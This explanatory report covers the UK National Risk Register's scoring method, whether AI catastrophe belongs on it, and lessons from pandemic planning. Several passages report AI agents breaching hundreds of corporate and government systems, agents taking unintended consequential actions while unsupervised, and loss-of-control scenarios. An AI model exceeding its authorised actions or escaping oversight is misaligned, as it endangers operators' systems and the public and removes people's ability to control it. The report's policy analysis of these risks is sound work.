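# AI Catastrophe in National Risk Assessments and in Public Warnings

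## How a national risk assessment works and what counts as an AI catastrophe

A national risk assessment is a government's internal ranking of the emergencies that could strike the country, by how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Governments use it to decide which plans to write, what to stockpile, which exercises to run and what to expect of local services. Many keep the full assessment secret and publish part of it as a risk register. Typical entries are floods, pandemics, power cuts and terrorist attacks.

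People disagree about whether such lists should include a catastrophe caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI), with its own likelihood and impact. They also disagree about how a government should speak to the public about an unprecedented event whose likelihood specialists dispute. A government can decide these questions separately. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary organisations, and its web page directs households to a separate website for advice. A new entry in the register would therefore reach few members of the public, and ministers can warn the public about a risk that has no entry.

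### What the assessment is for

The British system is the usual example because the government publishes its scales and much of its method. The government produces a classified National Security Risk Assessment and a public National Risk Register, which it first based directly on the classified assessment in 2023. The current register, published in July 2026, contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Officials leave out some highly sensitive matters and group other sensitive risks, publishing only each group's average score. A risk missing from the register may therefore still be in the classified assessment.

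Each risk in the assessment has a "lead government department", which must ensure that someone has planned for the emergency, the response and the recovery. Planners look for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity, and build general capabilities for those instead of writing a separate plan for each risk. These capabilities include national stockpiles, expert response teams, and ways to evacuate and shelter people. The Cabinet Office's 2026 progress report on *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describes an internal review of 23 such capabilities against the worst-case scenarios, and a three-day pandemic exercise called PEGASUS, the largest in the country's history. IBTimes UK reported in *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems* that a large home defence exercise will follow in 2027.

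England's 38 Local Resilience Forums, which are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health providers, also use the classified assessment to write risk registers for their own areas, so that a coastal county plans for storm surges and an industrial one for chemical accidents.

### The British method, step by step

For each risk, the responsible department first consults experts and settles on a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, which is the worst plausible version of the risk once assessors have excluded highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill, although the UK Government adds that the true share could be higher or lower. Excluding the extremes keeps planning proportionate, since a country could not afford to prepare for the worst imaginable version of every risk. The UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter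 1* gave the same rule in nearly the same words in 2015.

Departments then estimate the scenario's likelihood, which is the chance that it occurs at least once within a fixed period. The period is two years for malicious risks such as terrorism and cyber attack, because those threats change quickly, and five years for all other risks. Departments use data, models and expert analysis to estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards. For attacks, they assess the attackers' intent, the attackers' capability and the target's vulnerability, and combine the three judgements into one percentage.

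Because the two periods differ in length, a flood and a terrorist attack with the same likelihood score can have quite different chances of happening in a given year. If an attack has a 5% chance over two years and the rate stays constant, its chance over five years is about 12%.

The department then estimates the harm. According to a document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), once a scenario is agreed, central officials send departments a spreadsheet to fill in, using the same criteria for every risk. The criteria cover seven kinds of impact: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international relations. In the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025), assessors score each kind from 0 to 5, then combine the seven scores into an overall score from 1 to 5. They count mainly domestic harm, even when the event happens abroad,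 so the score would leave out most victims of a global catastrophe.

Each risk gets separate scores for likelihood and impact. The table gives the likelihood bands and the limits that the UK Government has published for two of the impact indicators.

| Score | Chance within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
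| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

These limits come from the 2025 edition. The 2026 guide has the same likelihood bands, and *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, in Infosecurity Magazine, gives figures for a "moderate" impact in the new edition that match the third row. Both scales are roughly logarithmic, with each limit about five times the one before (ten times for cost), so a rail accident and a pandemic can fit on one page.

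Panels of specialists from industry, universities, charities and government, each with an independent chair, then challenge the result. They correct the evidence, point out where it is limited and look for inconsistent scores. Finally, officials plot each risk on the *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Every score also has a confidence rating, which the register shows as lines extending from the plotted point.

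The Cabinet Office is reviewing its risk assessment method, partly so that it can consider several scenarios for a single risk, and plans to introduce changes from 2027.

### Expected loss, and what the matrix leaves out

Expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, is one simple way to compare a likely small disaster with an unlikely huge one.

- A 10% chance of 500 deaths: 0.10 × 500 = 50 expected deaths.
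- A 0.1% chance of one million deaths: 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths.

By this measure the second risk is twenty times as bad as the first, but it looks like the lesser risk on the matrix. If deaths alone set the impact score, the first risk gets 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact, which puts it among the more serious entries. The second gets 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, so its impact score is only one point higher even though its death toll is two thousand times as large.

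This happens because the top impact band starts just above 1,000 deaths and has no upper limit. If the second example involved 1,001 deaths instead of a million, the risk would stay in the same square, though the expected loss would fall from 1,000 deaths to about one. If the bands kept growing by a factor of five, a million deaths would fall in the ninth band. The lowest likelihood band has a similar defect, since a chance of one in a thousand and a chance of one in a million both score 1. The corner square therefore gives very little information about a *tail risk*, an outcome of low probability and very high impact.

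In the 2026 matrix, for example, a failure of the water supply is in the same square as a pandemic that makes half the population ill. Both deserve the label "catastrophic", but the square doesn't show which would be worse, or by how much.

Assessors exclude some of the tail earlier, when they choose the scenario, because they leave out unlikely extremes however severe they would be. Suppose a hazard has a 1% chance of killing 2,000 people and a further 0.01% chance of killing ten million. The smaller version contributes 20 expected deaths and the larger one 1,000. If assessors drop the larger version as too unlikely, they keep only about 2% of the expected deaths, and no later step in the method restores the rest.

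The matrix is reasonably defensible as a tool for preparing a response. The UK Government wants a representative set of scenarios from which planners can work out the common consequences, and does not claim to rank risks by expected loss or to capture every risk. A ceiling on severity does limited damage to that purpose, because past some point a worse scenario does not change how many beds or generators a country can afford to hold ready. The ceiling is much harder to defend for prevention, where the scale of the worst outcomes is a large part of the reason to spend money. Nor does this defence apply when a minister reads the matrix as a ranking of what matters most.

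Expected loss is only as reliable as the 0.1% probability, which someone has to estimate. If the true figure is 0.01%, the 1,000 expected deaths become 100. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to base the estimate on, as flood planners do for floods. The harm may be easier to estimate. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. That could narrow the range of costs, but the probability would still be a matter of judgement.

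### Acute and chronic risks

The register covers *acute* risks, which are discrete, time-bound events that need an emergency response, such as a fire, a flood or an attack. *Chronic* risks are continuous, long-term challenges that erode security, the economy or a way of life. Climate change and antimicrobial resistance are standard examples, and Britain also includes the evolving impact of AI. The government took chronic risks out of the register after the 2020 edition and now assesses them separately, because it judged that likelihood and impact scores suit them badly. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them.

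Chronic and acute risks interact. A warming climate brings more floods, and a pandemic would kill more people if antibiotics no longer worked on the secondary infections. A long-term trend in technology can also raise the chance of a sudden disaster, so a government that treats the trend as chronic still has to decide what to do about the disaster. The distinction matters for AI because a chronic risk is not plotted on the matrix and has no worst-case scenario for planners to test their preparations against.

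### Three kinds of AI catastrophe

In *misuse*, the most familiar kind, people use AI to cause deliberate, large-scale harm by making a biological or chemical weapon or by attacking computer systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes the weapons case in four steps: a model has the relevant knowledge, a malicious person uses it to develop a biological or chemical agent, the agent is released, and many people die. Removing that knowledge would also make the model less useful for medicine. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of a Harvard Kennedy School paper on AI-enabled terrorism, told the Harvard Gazette in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that he expects most of the danger to come from models whose developers control access but guard it poorly, and from open-weight models, which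 anyone can download and run.

*Loss of control* occurs when one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only with great expense or harm, or not at all. AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, have already exceeded their limits. According to the Harvard Gazette, agents from four American companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia in 2026. Such a breach is evidence about how loss of control might begin, but it does not meet the definition as long as people can stop the agents without great expense or harm.

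The third kind is the *failure of systems on which society depends*. Hospitals, banks or power grids come to rely on AI, the AI fails, and the failure spreads, with no need for an attacker or a runaway AI. Chin connects this with Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small faults in complex, tightly coupled systems can combine into a disaster that nobody foresaw. The 2026 register includes a similar scenario, a digital outage that shuts down communications, emergency services, transport and payments, though AI need not be the cause. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the scenario's official likelihood ranges from 1% to over 25%, and its impact from moderate to catastrophic. These ranges are very wide for a type of event that has already happened, in the global IT outage of July 2024.

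Chin reviews many other ways to divide these risks, finds the choice among them fairly subjective, and uses six categories, including environmental and geopolitical risk. Three are enough here because a risk assessment would treat each differently. Misuse is a malicious risk, so British assessors would look two years ahead and weigh intent, capability and vulnerability. They would assess system failure over five years, like any other accident. Loss of control is harder to classify. No human intends the harm, which suggests five years, but an agent that works around safeguards resembles an intruder more than a flood. Chin also distinguishes between sudden and gradual loss of control. A sudden loss would be an acute risk, while a gradual one, in which people hand over decisions bit by bit until they cannot take them back, looks chronic.

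There is also no agreed threshold for "catastrophe". Chin uses the word to mean something like several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. A survey of 272 experts, led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and described in TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?*, set the threshold at more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society. The Harvard paper counts a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds taken from laws on advanced AI. An attack that killed 60 people would be major by that definition but would score 3 out of 5 for deaths, or "moderate", on the British scale. Any claim about the likelihood of AI catastrophe depends heavily on which of these events the speaker has in mind.

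### Whether the probability is low

Experts and officials disagree about whether AI catastrophe is unlikely, though people often discuss it as a low-probability, high-impact risk. Experts in the MIT survey assessed 24 categories of AI risk over the next five years. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome on current trends, and five more than a 10% chance even with better safeguards. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* that dozens of current and former American officials put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10% or more. However, Sanger and Volz note in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that many computer scientists think the warnings are inflated, and that President Trump told a reporter he had no concerns about human extinction from AI.

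These numbers do not all measure the same thing. The MIT categories include inequality and unemployment, and $100 billion in losses is a far lower bar than a million deaths, so a 10% chance of "catastrophe" in that survey is not an estimate of the chance of mass death. The same probability can also get different labels. In its 2025 register, the UK Government described the 5–25% band as "highly unlikely", a term intelligence analysts use. In its 2026 guide, it labels the same band "High" for a pandemic. Everything in a risk register is fairly unlikely, so 10% is high by comparison. An AI catastrophe with that chance over five years would get the same likelihood score as the pandemic, while one with a 0.1% chance would be in the lowest band. A later section covers the estimates behind such figures and how much to trust them.

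## AI in the United Kingdom's National Risk Register

The British register contains no likelihood score for an AI catastrophe. Since adding AI to the register in 2023, the government has treated it as a chronic risk, which keeps it off the risk matrix, and as something that makes other emergencies more likely or more harmful. A minister has disclosed that a separate government register includes loss of control of AI, but very little else is known about its contents.

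### From a first mention to a chapter

AI entered the register in August 2023, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023). Officials described its implications as "spanning chronic and acute" risks, but both of their examples, more misinformation and weaker economic competitiveness, were slow harms. In the foreword, the UK Government said only that AI and similar technologies were bringing opportunities and "a number of risks".

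Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that the register "barely mentioned" AI and that ministers "don't know what to do" about it. He wanted the prime minister to set up a sub-committee of the National Security Council to track the risk. Three years later Jones, by then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, presented the 2026 edition to Parliament, with AI still classified as a chronic risk.

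The UK Government's 2025 National Risk Register covers chronic risks in its chapter on method and summarises acute risks in a later chapter. The Chronic Risks Analysis, published in July 2025, covers AI at greater length, in a four-page chapter. The chapter deals mainly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and much of it concerns harms that were already familiar in 2025. Models trained on biased data can produce unfair decisions. Attackers can skew a model's output by adding harmful data to its training set, which is known as data poisoning. Criminals can use AI to commit fraud and produce child sexual abuse material, and less skilled attackers can use it to break into computer systems.

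The economic part covers jobs in finance, insurance and other fields with repetitive tasks, the loss of income tax if fewer people work, unequal access to AI, and AI's energy use. The UK Government suggests that AI-enabled disinformation could deepen mistrust of government and the media in the short term, and that openly available models could make unsophisticated attackers more capable. It is unsure how many jobs AI will displace over the longer term. It also raises the possibility of an arms race in which countries pursue economic and military advantage and find it harder to agree on how to manage misuse.

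The chapter includes little about catastrophe. It mentions biological weapons only in a diagram of links to other risks, in a line about how frontier AI may help people design them. It does not mention loss of control. The closest phrase is "outpacing safety measures", which the opening definition lists among the challenges that come with rapid progress. The chapter includes AISI among its example mitigations, but describes only its testing, advice and work with other countries.

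### The question about loss of control

On 20 February 2026 an MP asked the Cabinet Office whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis (2026), replying five days later in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not say whether it would. He wrote that the government keeps all entries under review so that they remain the most suitable scenarios for emergency planning, and he pointed to the chronic entry in the 2025 register and to the Chronic Risks Analysis.

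Jarvis disclosed that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which covered "the full spectrum of AI risks that could impact the UK" across national security, defence, the economy and society, and included loss-of-control scenarios. The omission of loss of control from the published chapter therefore does not mean that officials had overlooked it, since some of them had written scenarios for it by early 2026 at the latest.

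Jarvis did not say in his answer how many scenarios there are, how severe they are, or whether anyone has estimated their likelihood. He also did not say whether the department uses the same scales as the national assessment, which would allow a comparison with floods or pandemics, whether outside experts challenge its work, or who reads it. Local Resilience Forums work from the classified national assessment, so a scenario that appears only in a department's own register would not reach them through that assessment.

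On the same day in February, the science department received a broader question about what assessment it had made of the risks from advanced AI across government. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister there, replied on 5 March in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He referred to the National Security Strategy and to AISI's work on cyber misuse, chemical and biological risks and autonomous AI, and acknowledged "the possibility of very rapid progress with transformative impacts on society and national security". He did not mention the AI risk register, although his department kept it and it was relevant to the question.

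It is also unclear who looks after the register now. By September 2026 Narayan had become Minister for AI. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to him from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, is addressed to both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. If the register has moved to the Cabinet Office, it would be in the same department as the officials who run the national assessment. Both ministers' answers came before the change, so neither settles the matter.

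### The 2026 edition

The next register came out on 14 July 2026. It lists 95 risks, up from 89, according to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article by BCI, a professional body for business continuity. The 95 consist of 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. The increase matches the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), which announced seven additions and the removal of one entry, on disruption to Russian gas supplies.

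The guide to the register describes seven new entries:

- interference in democratic processes
- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- disruption of data infrastructure without an attack
- digital resilience failure, the widespread digital outage described earlier
- serious disruption of the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the national gas transmission network

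The Cabinet Office also names a cyber attack on police systems, which would bring the total to eight unless this is the same entry as the disruption of criminal justice.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the cyber attacks on data, water and police systems all have a likelihood of 5–25% over two years and a "moderate" impact. In the water scenario, an attacker releases destructive malware in a company's control systems. The company can no longer see or control its equipment, a large population loses water and wastewater services, and recovery could take several months. Recovering from the attack on data centres could take days or weeks, and restoring lost information could take years. In the police scenario, the worst effects last several days, but the attack could compromise investigations and put officers at risk.

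Such different attacks may have identical scores because of how the government publishes them. In 2023 officials gave all cyber attacks one average score, also of moderate impact and 5–25% likelihood, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. The 2026 guide again uses a single number on the matrix for cyber attacks in general. If so, the published score has stayed in the same square through three years of rapid progress in AI. This is weak evidence that the danger has stayed the same, because each square covers a wide range and an average can hide a sharp rise in one kind of attack.

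Digital resilience failure has a much wider range of scores, but the guide's matrix appears to plot it in the middle, with a likelihood of 5–25% and a "significant" impact, one step below catastrophic.

AI appears throughout this edition as a cause of other risks. The Cabinet Office presented the cyber additions in the context of AI rapidly becoming more sophisticated and widespread. The UK Government explains in its guide that AI can automate cyber attacks, making them faster and more efficient and letting less skilled people carry them out. It also says it monitors how current and emerging AI capabilities affect the risks in the register.

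The guide, the Cabinet Office's announcement and the trade press's accounts of the new entries mention no standalone AI scenario. The guide does not name all 95 risks, so its omission alone would not prove that the register lacks one. But the guide still classes AI as a chronic risk, which is better evidence. The answer to the February question therefore seems to be no, at least for the public version.

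### Rare and unprecedented entries

The register includes catastrophic risks that the government considers very unlikely, so low likelihood does not explain the absence of AI. The clearest example is a national power outage, which the guide calls "a low likelihood but catastrophic level risk", one that could quickly cause water, communications and transport to fail too.

Three other catastrophic risks are lower on the matrix's likelihood scale than the power outage, so their likelihood is below 1% and probably in the lowest band, under 0.2%. One is a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. The register assesses malicious risks over two years, so at 0.2% the government would be planning for an attack with about a one in five hundred chance of happening in that period.

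The rule that assessors exclude "highly unlikely extremes" applies to versions of a risk that officials have already decided to assess. A department writing the scenario for a chemical attack leaves out the most far-fetched forms of attack but still assesses the risk of a chemical attack, however unlikely it is. Officials could treat AI the same way, by leaving out human extinction, for example, and planning for an AI agent that disables hospital systems for a week.

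The register also includes risks that lack a precedent. One entry concerns a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK or its allies, which the guide lists as an example of a "highly impactful" risk. No country has a record of such events from which to calculate their frequency. The pandemic entry covers a pathogen that nobody has yet identified, though past pandemics give assessors more evidence.

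These risks all take a form that planners can use. A power cut, for example, has a start, a duration and a list of services that stop working. The government keeps chronic risks off the matrix because it considers them "systemic and enduring". That description fits the effect of AI on jobs or public trust well, but not an attack or a breakdown that unfolds over a few days.

### What the chronic label changes

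Officials gather evidence on each chronic risk, imagine possible futures and map how the risk would affect other risks, but they do not score it. The UK Government also invites organisations to use the analysis in workshops. Participants choose several chronic risks, write short scenarios in which the risks combine, trace the consequences from one year ahead to twenty years and beyond, and then choose countermeasures. In one worked example, which combines AI, cyber security and skills shortages, criminals use AI to design better ransomware and firms cannot hire enough people to defend themselves.

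In one respect, this method is more open to extreme events than the method for acute risks. The instructions recommend a session in which "nothing is rejected as too improbable", although they also tell groups to avoid dwelling on utopias or dystopias. But if workshop participants imagined a loss of control, the result would be a discussion, not an entry that a government department must plan for. The AI chapter also does not name a department to lead the response to an AI emergency.

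The Chronic Risks Analysis may also age quickly. Ministers described it as a snapshot and plan to publish a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which can last until 2029. According to its AI chapter, which takes the figure from a 2023 review, the computing power used to train models doubles every three to four months. At that rate it would grow eight- to sixteen-fold in a year.

AI's absence from the matrix matters most to people who use it for planning, and many organisations do not. BCI reports that only a little over 40% of organisations use national or industry risk registers when looking for emerging threats.

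Labelling AI a chronic risk creates one firm duty. Each time the government updates the classified assessment and the register, the owners of acute risks must produce evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, appear in those acute risks, interact with them and make them worse. For instance, officials responsible for the risk of a cyber attack on a water company would have to consider whether AI helps attackers find a way in.

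That evidence may not change the published score. If officials found that AI had raised the likelihood of such an attack from 6% to 24%, the score would still be 4 even though the likelihood had quadrupled, because both figures fall in the 5–25% band. If the government then published only an average for all cyber attacks, readers could not see the change. Officials might record it in the classified assessment, where it could still affect planning.

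The duty also works better for some AI catastrophes than for others. The table matches the kinds of catastrophe described in the previous section with the nearest entries in the 2026 register.

| AI catastrophe | Nearest published entry | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse for weapons | chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | under 1% in two years | catastrophic |
| Misuse for hacking | cyber attacks on data, water or police systems | 5–25% in two years | moderate |
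| Failure of systems society depends on | digital resilience failure | 1% to over 25% in five years | moderate to catastrophic |
| Loss of control | none identified | none | none |

Each score covers all causes of the risk in that entry, and the government has not published the share it attributes to AI. An assessor can still add AI to any of the first three rows. An attack by a terrorist who used an AI model to design a pathogen still counts as terrorism, and a hospital whose computers have failed needs much the same help whether AI or a faulty update caused the failure.

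No entry in the register covers loss of control, so no risk owner has to report on it. The cyber entries come closest, but British assessors estimate the likelihood of an attack partly from the attacker's intent. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement of 7 September, describes incidents that would be hard to assess this way. Operators had given AI agents a task, usually with rules or details about the environment, and left them to work for hours or days with little or no supervision. The agents then took "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended". OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported such cases over the summer. Assessors could still judge an agent's capability and the weakness of its target, but there may be no hostile person whose plans an intelligence service could study.

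### Decisions since the summer of 2026

The government began to promise preparations of this kind on 12 October, when the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced a package of measures. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, the government said it would prepare better for serious incidents involving autonomous AI and look at how to identify and report such incidents and near misses. Narayan called a major cyber attack on Britain, similar to a recent breach of Australian healthcare, "likely, if not inevitable".

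Preparing for a serious incident with autonomous AI is close to the purpose of the register's worst-case scenarios. But the measures were still vague. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, objected that they included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the British framework for AI safety. The first is that the government has not defined acceptable harms from AI or risk thresholds. The committee wants ministers to make those decisions and answer to Parliament for them. An entry in the register would not settle how much risk the country should accept, because the matrix measures how severe an event would be. The entry would at least put AI on a published scale of deaths and economic costs, next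 to other emergencies.

On 29 November the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, and the government published the letter the next day. AISI told him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham repeated the warning to a committee of MPs.

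Burnham's response was mainly about political control and diplomacy. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced an AI Cabinet Committee chaired by Burnham, a proposed G20 agreement, and work by AISI on international standards. The committee is close to what Jones asked for in 2023. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported on 1 December that a National Cyber Action Plan was due the following week.

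Neither these announcements nor The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, published on 2 December, mentions a decision to add AI to the register or to publish the loss-of-control scenarios that Jarvis had disclosed. The register already covers some of the danger officials described. The National Cyber Security Centre has said Britain should be ready for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, the period the register uses for malicious risks. The register still has no public entry for the loss of control that AISI warned about.

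Officials are reviewing the risk assessment method and plan changes from 2027. If they adopt several scenarios for a single risk, they could write one cyber scenario in which a criminal group attacks and another in which an AI agent attacks without anyone directing it to. They could then keep AI itself as a chronic risk.

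## Pandemics and space weather on the British register

The lack of an AI entry matters only if entries change what a government does. Pandemics and severe space weather are useful tests because both are rare and have been on the register for more than a decade, and independent bodies have examined how officials prepared for each. COVID-19 tested the pandemic preparations in 2020. No solar storm as large as the register's scenario has struck since space weather was added, so the evidence on those preparations comes from auditors.

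### Two disease scenarios before 2020

Before COVID-19, assessors used only two reasonable worst-case scenarios for infectious disease in people. One was an influenza pandemic, and the other was an "emerging infectious disease", a new infection other than influenza that would cause a limited outbreak. The table gives the assumptions from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (July 2024).

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: other casualties |
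|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

In the influenza scenario, half the population falls ill. The 2019 estimate of 820,000 deaths matches the government's planning assumption that 2.5% of those people would die (32.8 million × 0.025 = 820,000). On the government's current scale of deaths, 820,000 is well within the open-ended top band, and 200 is the upper limit of the middle band.

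COVID-19, a new infectious disease that was not influenza, killed well over 200,000 people in the UK. That is more than a thousand times the number of deaths in the 2019 scenario for such a disease, and roughly a quarter of the number in the influenza scenario.

These figures are hard to compare because they rest on different assumptions. For influenza, assessors left out the effect of any countermeasures because they could not predict how well those would work against an unknown virus. For the emerging disease, they assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. The COVID-19 toll fits neither assumption, since it came despite lockdowns and, later, vaccines.

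The figure of 200 deaths also had a weak basis. In 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, which advised the Department of Health, said there was likely to be an outbreak like that of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease that spread in 2002 and 2003. The committee warned that beyond this, "no estimate of likelihood or impact could at this stage be suggested". The department built its scenario on SARS alone, which the Inquiry called a significant error. SARS never spread easily enough to cause a pandemic, and planners had no scenario for another new disease that did.

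Officials saw no need for a second pandemic scenario on the scale of influenza because they had assumed that influenza could represent every kind of pandemic. Rarity does not explain the omission. In 2014 and 2016 assessors excluded a risk only if its chance of occurring within five years was below 1 in 20,000, and in 2019 the limit was 1 in 100,000 over one to two years. After SARS and a later coronavirus disease, MERS, it would have been hard to argue that a coronavirus pandemic was less likely than that. Several departments and witnesses described COVID-19 to the Inquiry as a "black swan", a catastrophe that nobody could have foreseen, but the Inquiry disagreed.

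### What the Inquiry found

The Inquiry criticised officials for preparing for influenza but no other disease on that scale, and so giving too little thought to mass testing, contact tracing and isolation. It did not blame them for worrying about influenza, which experts throughout the Western world considered the greatest large-scale health emergency and which the Inquiry still ranks as the greatest pandemic risk.

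The assessments were also falsely reassuring about smaller outbreaks. Between 2008 and 2019 officials wrote repeatedly that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked to see it and received only interim plans from two public health agencies, one for SARS (2003) and one for MERS (2014). It was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

A second fault was that officials planned to cope with a pandemic rather than to prevent its spread. In the influenza strategy of 2011, the only British strategy for a disease on that scale, the health department assumed that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible. The department aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. Applied to the population of 2020, the strategy's assumptions gave up to 837,500 deaths in total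 (67 million × 0.5 × 0.025). The Inquiry observed that when people called the UK well prepared before COVID-19, they meant that the country should be able to manage that many deaths.

Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" did more damage than planning for the wrong virus. He had been responsible for the strategy since July 2018, so he had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He believed officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic but were right to have a practical plan in case everything else failed.

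The government had received this criticism years earlier. Mark Walport, then chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in October 2013 that officials used the risk assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but only "variably" for prevention. He repeated the point twice in 2014 and told the Inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". In 2017 a steering board for the next assessment agreed that supporting prevention decisions was admirable, but did not want this to reduce the document's "agility".

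Risk assessment was also too loosely connected to the country's ability to respond. In Northern Ireland, the health department warned in its own risk register in 2018–19 that health and social care might be unable to respond to an emergency because of inadequate planning. Officials took too little action, and the Inquiry heard that they lacked the resources. In Wales, the government named pandemic influenza in its 2014 corporate register, but by 2019 it had grouped all civil emergencies under a general "disruption event". The register's scores implied that the government had become better able to cope, and its most senior official later admitted that the scores had probably given "inappropriate assurance".

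The Inquiry wants assessors to identify a risk, build the capabilities to meet it, and then recalculate the risk based on the capabilities that exist. A country that can test and trace millions of people faces a smaller pandemic risk than one that cannot, even if the virus is the same.

Assessors had also overlooked the harm the response itself could do. The British economy shrank by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown. Two years later, a government board found that officials still had no full assessment of the risks of such measures. Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor, had warned in July 2019 that the national risk assessment did not adequately capture how one risk can set off or amplify another.

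A worst-case scenario can also mislead officials during an emergency. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that Mark Sedwill, the former cabinet secretary, told the Inquiry that the government was slow to act early in the outbreak partly because it focused on how likely the worst case was.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the system by arguing that no government could plan for everything, so officials used the scenarios to identify general capabilities and expected to adapt them when an emergency came. Her team did not have the capacity to write several pandemic scenarios. The point about capacity is fair, but it would be strong only if COVID-19 had been one of hundreds of equally plausible surprises. Two coronaviruses had already caused serious outbreaks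 in the previous twenty years, and a single extra scenario would have covered a third coronavirus.

### Reviews of the method and what followed

Concern about the method predates COVID-19. In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, recorded unease that people would take the reasonable worst case as a prediction. The Blackett review of high-impact, low-probability risks (2011), under the government's chief scientific adviser, urged departments to make more use of outside experts. Yet nobody outside government reviewed the National Security Risk Assessment as a whole until 2021, when the Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to do it.

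The Academy's final report, delivered in September 2021, recommended a range of scenarios for each risk and a cross-government study of how risks connect. It also advised that likelihood "should not be the main driver for prioritisation", because assessors can rarely estimate it with confidence for every risk. The Academy said they should give more weight to an event's impact and to how well the country could prevent or handle it, and the Inquiry agreed.

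This advice would give higher priority to a severe event that the country could not handle, even if specialists disagreed about its probability. But officials can imagine far more catastrophes than they can afford to prepare for, and if likelihood counts for little, they need another reason to leave some out. Looking for capabilities that would help in many scenarios partly helps, but it does not settle how much to spend on a capability that only one unlikely event would require.

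The government acted on parts of the review. In 2022 it replaced the influenza scenario with a more generic pandemic scenario, and it now assesses chronic risks separately. Assessors have also lengthened the period over which they assess the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards, from one to two years in 2019 to five years. This change can move a risk into a higher likelihood band even though the danger is the same.

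Introducing several scenarios for each risk has taken much longer. The current review of the method began only in late 2025, and the changes planned for 2027 will come six years after the Academy's report and seventeen years after Hine's.

The UK and devolved governments responded to the Inquiry in January 2025. In an update that July, the UK Government (2025) accepted that risks affecting the whole of society need stronger central direction, and made the Cabinet Office joint leader for each of them. It kept lead departments, arguing that they have the expertise and know their sectors. It declined to write the single UK-wide strategy the Inquiry wanted, which it considered unwieldy and a poor fit with devolution. It also set up the expert panels that now challenge the scores, and began a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering to assess a wider range of scenarios alongside the country's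 capacity to respond.

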